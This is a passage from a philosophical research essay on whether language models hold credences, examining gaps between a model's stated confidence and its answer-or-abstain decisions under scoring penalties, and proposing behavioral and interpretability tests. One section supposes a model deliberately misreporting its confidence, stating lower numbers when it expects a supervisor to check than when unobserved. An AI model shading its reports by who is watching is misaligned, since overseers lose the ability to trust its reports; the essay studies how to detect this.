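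A more direct test would be to change the reasoning and check whether the choice changes with it. Under the lopsided rule, an experimenter could take a model's own correct derivation, replace 0.875 with 0.8 throughout, and let the model continue to its report. If it reported 0.8, it would be taking the number from its written work. If it reported 0.7 with both the original and the edited derivation, the derivation would have had no visible effect on the report. A report of 0.875 would be harder to interpret, because the model might have detected the change and redone the calculation.

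## What the gap implies for attributing credences

Suppose an experiment turned up a clear comprehension–behavior gap in a language model. It would be tempting to conclude that the model has no degrees of belief and only produces numbers that look like them. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A subject gives the optimal report if it has a credence in the event, wants the highest expected score, understands which report its credence calls for, and carries out its choice correctly.
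2. The model understands which report is best.
3. The model's report is not the best one.
4. Therefore the model has no credence in the event, does not want the score, or fails to carry out its choice.

The argument is valid, but only one of the three possibilities in its conclusion is about credences. ("Wanting" need not mean anything mysterious here. A model wants the score, in the sense that matters, if its choices tend toward options with higher scores.)

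An invented case makes the possibilities easier to compare. An experimenter asks a model a factual question and tells it that a correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −9. The model states a confidence of 0.6 in its answer. When asked above what confidence answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, it correctly derives 0.9, but it still answers the question. At its stated confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points, while abstaining scores 0.

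Even the claim that the model chose badly needs some care, because it depends on the model's credence, and the experimenter has only the stated 0.6. Supplying a probability removes that doubt, but then a bad report is little evidence about the model's own credences. For example, if a model reports 0.7 instead of 0.875 under the lopsided rule for an urn with seven red balls and three blue ones, that is little evidence that it has no opinion about the urn.

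### Understanding a rule and applying it to oneself

Experiments by Danz and colleagues suggest that in people, the premise about understanding is usually the one that fails. Current reasoning models can do the algebra, so the premise looks safer for them. But a comprehension test normally supplies the probability, and the argument holds only if the model applies the rule to a probability of its own. A model that turns a supplied 0.7 into 0.875 has shown that it can use the formula. To report on its own answer, it also needs a probability to put into the formula, and Moon's small models had no reliable one.

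Students and language models also differ in memory. A student who works out the best report in the morning can remember it in the afternoon. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model normally starts every conversation in the same state. A derivation in one conversation is therefore unavailable in the next. Passing the test shows that the model can derive the best report, but the argument requires that it has done so by the time it reports. Putting the test and the report in one conversation solves this problem, but the test may then change the behavior that the experimenter wanted to explain.

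In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing truths about how to do it. On this distinction, a subject can state a rule and not follow it. If applying a rule well always meant first consulting another rule about how to apply it, nobody could ever begin. A subject must therefore be able to apply some rules without consulting others, and asking it to derive the best report doesn't test that ability.

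If the model does understand, though, a bad report counts against a credence only to the extent that a subject without a credence would be more likely to give it. The Pittsburgh students with full payment details gave false reports 41.5% of the time. Even if subjects without a credence always gave false reports, one false report would multiply the odds that a subject has no credence by only 1/0.415, or about 2.4. A comprehension test strengthens the evidence by screening out subjects who misunderstand. If those who pass and have a credence gave false reports only 5% of the time, a rate nobody has measured for models, one false report could multiply the odds by up to 20.

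### What a credence is supposed to do

Whether a bad choice can count against attributing a credence depends on what a credence is. Frank Ramsey, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, wrote in the 1920s that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he dropped this psychological reading and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility.

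The two readings resemble two positions that Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, call mentalism and behaviorism. Mentalists take a credence to be a real state of mind that combines with desires to cause behavior, while behaviorists take it to be a number that a theorist works out from a consistent pattern of choices. If the choices of the model in the example show that it cares only about points, a behaviorist would say that its credence is at least 0.9 and that "0.6" is just something it wrote, not a belief it acted against. The argument above therefore makes sense only for mentalists, who can allow that the model has a credence but misreports it.

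Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it in the mentalist sense. Their evidence is that these researchers cite a model's reports and the variation in its answers, rather than consistent choices. They also note that researchers worry about a model merely imitating a well-calibrated person, which would not matter if the researchers only wanted useful numbers.

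There are good reasons not to define credences by bets, even for people. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), imagine a Zen monk who has credences about the world but no preferences between outcomes, and so no inclination to bet. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The Interference Problem for the Betting Interpretation*, add that being offered a bet can change what a person expects. If a stranger offers you generous odds that a coin will land heads, you may start to wonder whether the coin is fair. Similarly, a penalty of 100 might lead a model to treat the question as a trick. Wang and colleagues' models showed little sign of this, since their stated confidence stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. Still, a choice made under a rule may reflect a credence that the rule has altered.

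### Separate habits of answering

On the most skeptical reading of the example, nothing in the model connects its three replies, and none of them draws on a probability that the answer is correct. The model would write 0.6 because moderate numbers often follow questions about confidence, derive 0.9 because it can do algebra, and answer the question because chat models nearly always do.

This reading fits models whose decisions hardly respond to the penalty. It also explains why a model would talk about its confidence at all. Keeling and Street don't count such talk as evidence of credences. Their reason is that models learn to mimic the language of people, who do have credences, but produce it by mechanisms unlike those behind human speech. A model could therefore learn to write "I'm about 60% sure" whether or not it has a credence of about 60%.

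But if a model's reports and decisions came from unconnected habits, they should not line up with one another or with the truth, and in several experiments they did. GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. GPT-5.5 with reasoning nearly always made decisions that matched the probabilities it reported in other conversations. A skeptic can reply that these are subtler habits, each responding separately to how familiar a question looks. But habits that make a model more cautious on questions it is likely to get wrong, whether it is rating, betting or abstaining, serve most of the functions of a credence.

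Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could have beliefs even if all it does is predict the next word, because tracking the truth might help it predict text. They think some skeptics deny this because they confuse goals with means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, but humans still track the truth in some areas because it helps them reproduce.

An experimenter could seek support for the skeptical reading by asking a model about the same claim in many ways. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.6 that its answer was right and 0.7 that it was wrong, then answered at a penalty of 99 and abstained at a penalty of 1. A model might do this once by chance. But if its replies, averaged over many repetitions, were no more consistent than randomly shuffled replies to different questions, there would be no consistency for a credence to explain.

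### A credence without an interest in points

Perhaps the model is 60% confident but doesn't care about the score. Economists pay their subjects real money, whereas a model is only told about points. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model cannot receive a payment and might not care about money if it could. They conclude that bets and scoring rules are ineffective for eliciting a model's beliefs.

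A model might instead favor being helpful, which usually means giving an answer. If answering is worth b extra points to it, the model in the example does best by answering whenever

0.6 − 0.4 × 9 + b > 0,

which requires b to be above 3. This gives the explanation something to be wrong about. At a penalty of 99, answering has an expected score of −39, so a model for which helpfulness is worth 5 points would answer at a penalty of 9 and abstain at 99. Wang and colleagues' models hardly became more cautious at penalties up to 100, so a fixed preference of moderate size can't explain their behavior. Complete indifference to the points could.

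However, complete indifference to points is hard to reconcile with other experiments. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models almost always refused a plain gamble in which they could only lose points. In Zhang and colleagues', models chose the option with the highest reward when the prompt printed the rewards. To keep the explanation, we would have to say that models care about points in those settings but not when the points come with a factual question. That could be true, but we can't explain much by positing a new motive whenever a prediction fails.

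*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) discusses a similar problem with ordinary beliefs. People who believe that the ice is thin normally warn other skaters. Someone who says nothing may still believe it, if he hasn't seen the skaters or would enjoy watching them fall in. Such excuses must be limited, because with enough of them anyone could count as believing anything. Schwitzgebel's rough test is to reject an excuse when allowing it would make the generalization useless.

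An experimenter could test whether the model lacks a motive to score well by replacing the points with something it reliably tries to avoid, such as a nurse acting on a wrong dose. If the model then abstained when its confidence was low and answered when it was high, with its stated confidence unchanged, its earlier answers would seem to reflect indifference to points. Abstaining on every question would not be enough to show this, since a frightening story might make the model cautious about everything.

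### A credence that only some tasks can use

People often have information they can use for one purpose but not for another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of Jack, whose neighbor Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with the name, even though the same piece of information answers both questions.

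Similarly, many people get stuck when asked for an English word that ends in "mt", even though most people know how to spell "dreamt".

Elga and Rayo describe such subjects with an access table, which lists the information available in each kind of situation. They would prefer to put a whole set of credences in every row, and *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* develops a decision theory of this kind, in which one state of mind is a family of credence functions. The best choice in a situation is then the one with the highest expected utility according to the credences in that row. For the model in the example, the table might be:

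| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| The experimenter asks how likely the answer is to be correct | The answer has a probability of 0.6 |
| The experimenter asks when answering pays | The break-even threshold is 0.9 |
| The experimenter asks the question and states the penalty | The answer itself, but nothing about its reliability |

On this reading, the model has a credence of 0.6 in the first situation but can't use it in the last. Sun and colleagues' hail experiment fits this well, since the small model's improved probabilities helped its warnings much more when the probabilities were still in view.

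Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between knowing how and knowing that may also be a difference in access. To turn a bicycle right, riders typically begin by steering left. Competent cyclists do this easily, but most would say the opposite if asked how they turn. The model in the example has the reverse problem, since it explains the task well but performs it badly.

But an access table with a separate row for every prompt would fit any behavior without explaining it. Elga and Rayo therefore require situations that are specific enough to account for the subject's choices, but general enough that the table still describes those choices systematically. A row for "questions with a stated penalty" meets this standard more easily than a row for "questions with a penalty of 9 and a request to be brief". Moon's results give reason for caution, because a single line of wording often changed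 the models' decisions more than the threshold did.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different objection with the example of a bad chess player, who takes both the rules and the position of the pieces into account and still picks the worse move. The player had all the information but failed to put it together. If the model writes down 0.6 and 0.9 in one conversation and answers in the next line, it is like the chess player, and a table of the information available to it doesn't show what went wrong. Schwarz considers divided belief a promising account of such failures, but a crude simplification.

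The access reading is therefore most plausible when the three replies come from separate conversations. An experimenter could test it by showing the model its own 0.6 before the decision, as Sun and colleagues did with GPT-5.5's probabilities. If the model then abstained, it might have lacked access before, or it might have become more cautious because the prompt mentioned doubt, as Wu and colleagues' models did when the steps came in separate prompts. So the experimenter should also insert 0.95 into some prompts. A model that uses the number will answer when shown 0.95 and abstain when shown 0.6.

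### A slip between decision and output

A person can have a credence, want the money, know the right report and still press the wrong key. A language model can make a similar mistake because of how it produces text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model in the example gives "abstain" a probability of 0.95 and "answer" a probability of 0.05, it will answer about once in 20 attempts by chance alone.

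Slips of this sort should be rare and go in both directions, so they are a poor explanation for most of the failures in the experiments. Wang and colleagues' models erred mostly by answering, and GPT-5-nano went against its stated confidence about four times out of five, which is often enough to be its normal behavior.

Repeating a single case is an easy way to check for slips. Users can also change the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the likelier tokens. With two options, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A 5% chance of answering falls to about 0.3%, while an 80% chance rises to about 94%. A wrong decision was probably a slip if it disappears at low temperatures, and was not one if it becomes more frequent.

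This test works best when the decision is a single word. A model that reasons for several pages makes thousands of draws before it decides, and a small accident early on can lead to a confident mistake at the end. Human errors can also be hard to classify. Schwitzgebel describes a driver, Ben, who reads that a bridge is closed and realizes that he needs another route. He drives toward the bridge the next morning and again the morning after. Doing this once looks like a slip, but by the second morning it is less clear what Ben believes about the bridge.

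### A number the model does not believe

The model may also have a credence of 0.95 and write 0.6. Answering then has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the model is right to answer but misreports its confidence. It might give the lower number because modest replies earned better ratings during training, or because a low number protects it from blame. People can also gain by misreporting, as the earlier example of the party loyalist shows.

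This reading can fit almost any result, because for any stated number and any choice, one can invent a hidden credence and a hidden aim that would make both sensible. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues concede that their tests cannot rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

A false number also doesn't show that the misreport was deliberate. A model could have learned to sound modest without tracking a more accurate number, in which case it would be badly calibrated but not hiding anything. Checking outcomes partly helps. If 60% of the answers the model rates at 0.6 are correct, then 0.6 was a good estimate, and we need to explain why the model decided to answer (unless it has a hidden credence that is much too high).

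Evidence of a deliberate misreport would have to show that the number the model states depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose the model states 0.6 when it expects a supervisor to check its mistakes, and 0.95 when it expects nobody to. If its accuracy and its willingness to answer stay the same, the most natural explanation is that it adjusts the number for its reader. An internal signal that also stayed the same would make the case much stronger.

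### Between having a credence and lacking one

On each reading so far, the model either has a credence of 0.6 or does not. Schwitzgebel doubts that this kind of question always has an answer. One of his examples is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But her everyday reactions are systematically biased. Black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and a good comment from one of them surprises her more than it should.

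Philosophers disagree about what people like Juliet believe. Some think she believes what she sincerely judges to be true, and others that she believes what her behavior suggests. Rowbottom argues in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that a person's degree of belief may change with the context. *Dissonance and Irrationality* (2014) argues that such a person has two contradictory beliefs, partly on the ground that Schwitzgebel's view fails to capture the person's inner conflict.

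Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is somewhere in between. Following Ryle, he takes a belief to be a large group of tendencies to say, do, infer and feel certain things. A person can have some of these tendencies without the others, just as someone can be honest about everything except dating. In such cases, an accurate account describes which of the tendencies the person has. He adds that a single degree of confidence often can't do this, because the tendencies vary in more than one way. The model in the example speaks as if its answer had a probability of 0.6 and acts as if the probability were above 0.9, so a credence of 0.75 would describe neither its speech nor its actions.

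Rowbottom's view may suit language models better than it suits people. Schwitzgebel objects that it leaves nothing to say about Juliet's general attitude while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. Between conversations, a model isn't doing anything. Only its fixed weights persist, and they lead to different behavior with different prompts. It is less obvious for a model than for Juliet that there has to be a general attitude beyond that behavior.

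Which tendencies matter most depends on why we are asking. In a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel argues for an account of belief that requires more than sincere agreement, because we should care most about how people act overall. A hospital that needs a model to hold back when it is unsure should care about what the model does at each level of risk. A doctor who only wants to know how far to trust an answer can use the stated 0.6 if about 60% of the answers given that number are correct.

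### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity in far more detail than a person's. Since models' behavior gives limited evidence and ordinary rewards may not work on them, Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look for beliefs there. They set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
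- Coherence: it obeys logic or the laws of probability, at least roughly, and does not change when a sentence is reworded.
- Uniformity: it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy alone is not enough to attribute credences to a model. Other researchers had trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones. It did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probe had picked up something other than truth that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

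A gap between comprehension and behavior bears mainly on the use condition, which applies to internal representations. Even if the stated 0.6 has no influence on whether the model answers, the model may still meet this condition, because the number need not come from the representation that drives the choice. A model could have a belief-like state that determines when it answers and an unrelated tendency to write 0.6.

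Interventions could distinguish these possibilities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe work by Marks and Tegmark, who looked for the direction in a model's activity that distinguishes true from false statements, then altered the activity along it to see whether the model's judgments changed. In the example, an experimenter would find such a direction using statements unrelated to penalties or abstaining, which would avoid the ambiguity in Kumaran and colleagues' intervention. The experimenter would then shift the model's activity along that direction and observe both the stated confidence and the decision. If the two changed together, a common state would probably be behind them, while a change in only one would support the skeptical reading.

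A representation can pass the test of use without showing what the model will do with it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that more true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. They also accept that there may be no representation that meets the conditions. The evidence on uniformity is discouraging so far, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction representing truth could differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

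Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, because a model's internal activity contains information about what is true. But a model might represent truth without degrees of confidence, and the information could exist in a state that is not a belief. They add that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may fail.

One of these methods uses the probability that a model assigns to the word "Yes". Keeling and Street's example is the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" Suppose a model assigns 0.45 to "Yes", 0.09 to other affirmative words such as "sure", 0.36 to "No" and its equivalents, and 0.10 to everything else. Its credence is then 0.45 if only "Yes" counts, 0.54 if all affirmative words count, and 0.54/0.90 = 0.60 if only affirmations and denials are considered. Keeling and Street reject all three calculations. The last is the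 most sensible, but it leaves out words like "probably" and "unsure", which express an attitude too. Rewording the question can also change all the probabilities, even if the fact in question stays the same.

Another method counts how often the model gives the same answer. This frequency depends on the temperature, which the user chooses and which is not a fact about the model. A model that says "yes" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will say it about 69% of the time at 0.5 and 55% at 2, assuming that "yes" and "no" are its only options. Keeling and Street see some justification for using the temperature from training, usually 1, and drawing from the full range of tokens, but they find no account of why the resulting frequencies should reveal a credence.

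Their objection to stated confidence is that any single number is the result of a random draw. That is a good reason not to infer a credence from one reply, but a weaker reason to ignore the average of many. A more serious problem is that averaging removes only random error. If a model always gives 0.6 when its decisions fit a credence of 0.95, the average of a thousand replies will still be 0.6.

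### Good reports without credences

Conversely, a subject that always gives the optimal report may have no credence at all, because many simpler processes, such as copying a supplied probability, can produce the same report. A program that outputs a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated in a city where it rains on 30% of days. For a forecaster who knows nothing else, 30% is also the optimal report under the quadratic rule. Yet few people would say that the program has a degree of belief about today's weather.

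Training on a scoring rule makes this a practical problem because it rewards reports that score well, whatever produces them. The hail experiment showed that such training can improve a model's reports while hardly improving its decisions. If training closed the gap between reports and decisions only in the setting used for training, the model's reports would improve without becoming better evidence of a credence.

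Consistency between reports and decisions is stronger evidence than good reports alone. Yamin and colleagues see their two tests as a way to put Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use into practice. They prove that the tests together are as strong as possible when the experimenter sees only reports, decisions and outcomes and assumes nothing about the model's goals. A model passes both exactly when its behavior is indistinguishable from that of some nearly rational decision maker who holds the reported beliefs.

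Stronger evidence would come from a model using its confidence in ways that nobody trained. Suppose a model has learned in training to state well-calibrated confidence in its answers, and it gives one answer a probability of 0.9. The experimenter then mentions that the book containing the answer is full of errors. A model that had learned only to produce good numbers might lower its stated confidence and change nothing else. But suppose the model also declined to answer at a penalty of 4, took the other side of a bet, advised the user to check another source and became less sure of everything else it had drawn from the book. A credence would then be the simplest explanation for all of these changes.
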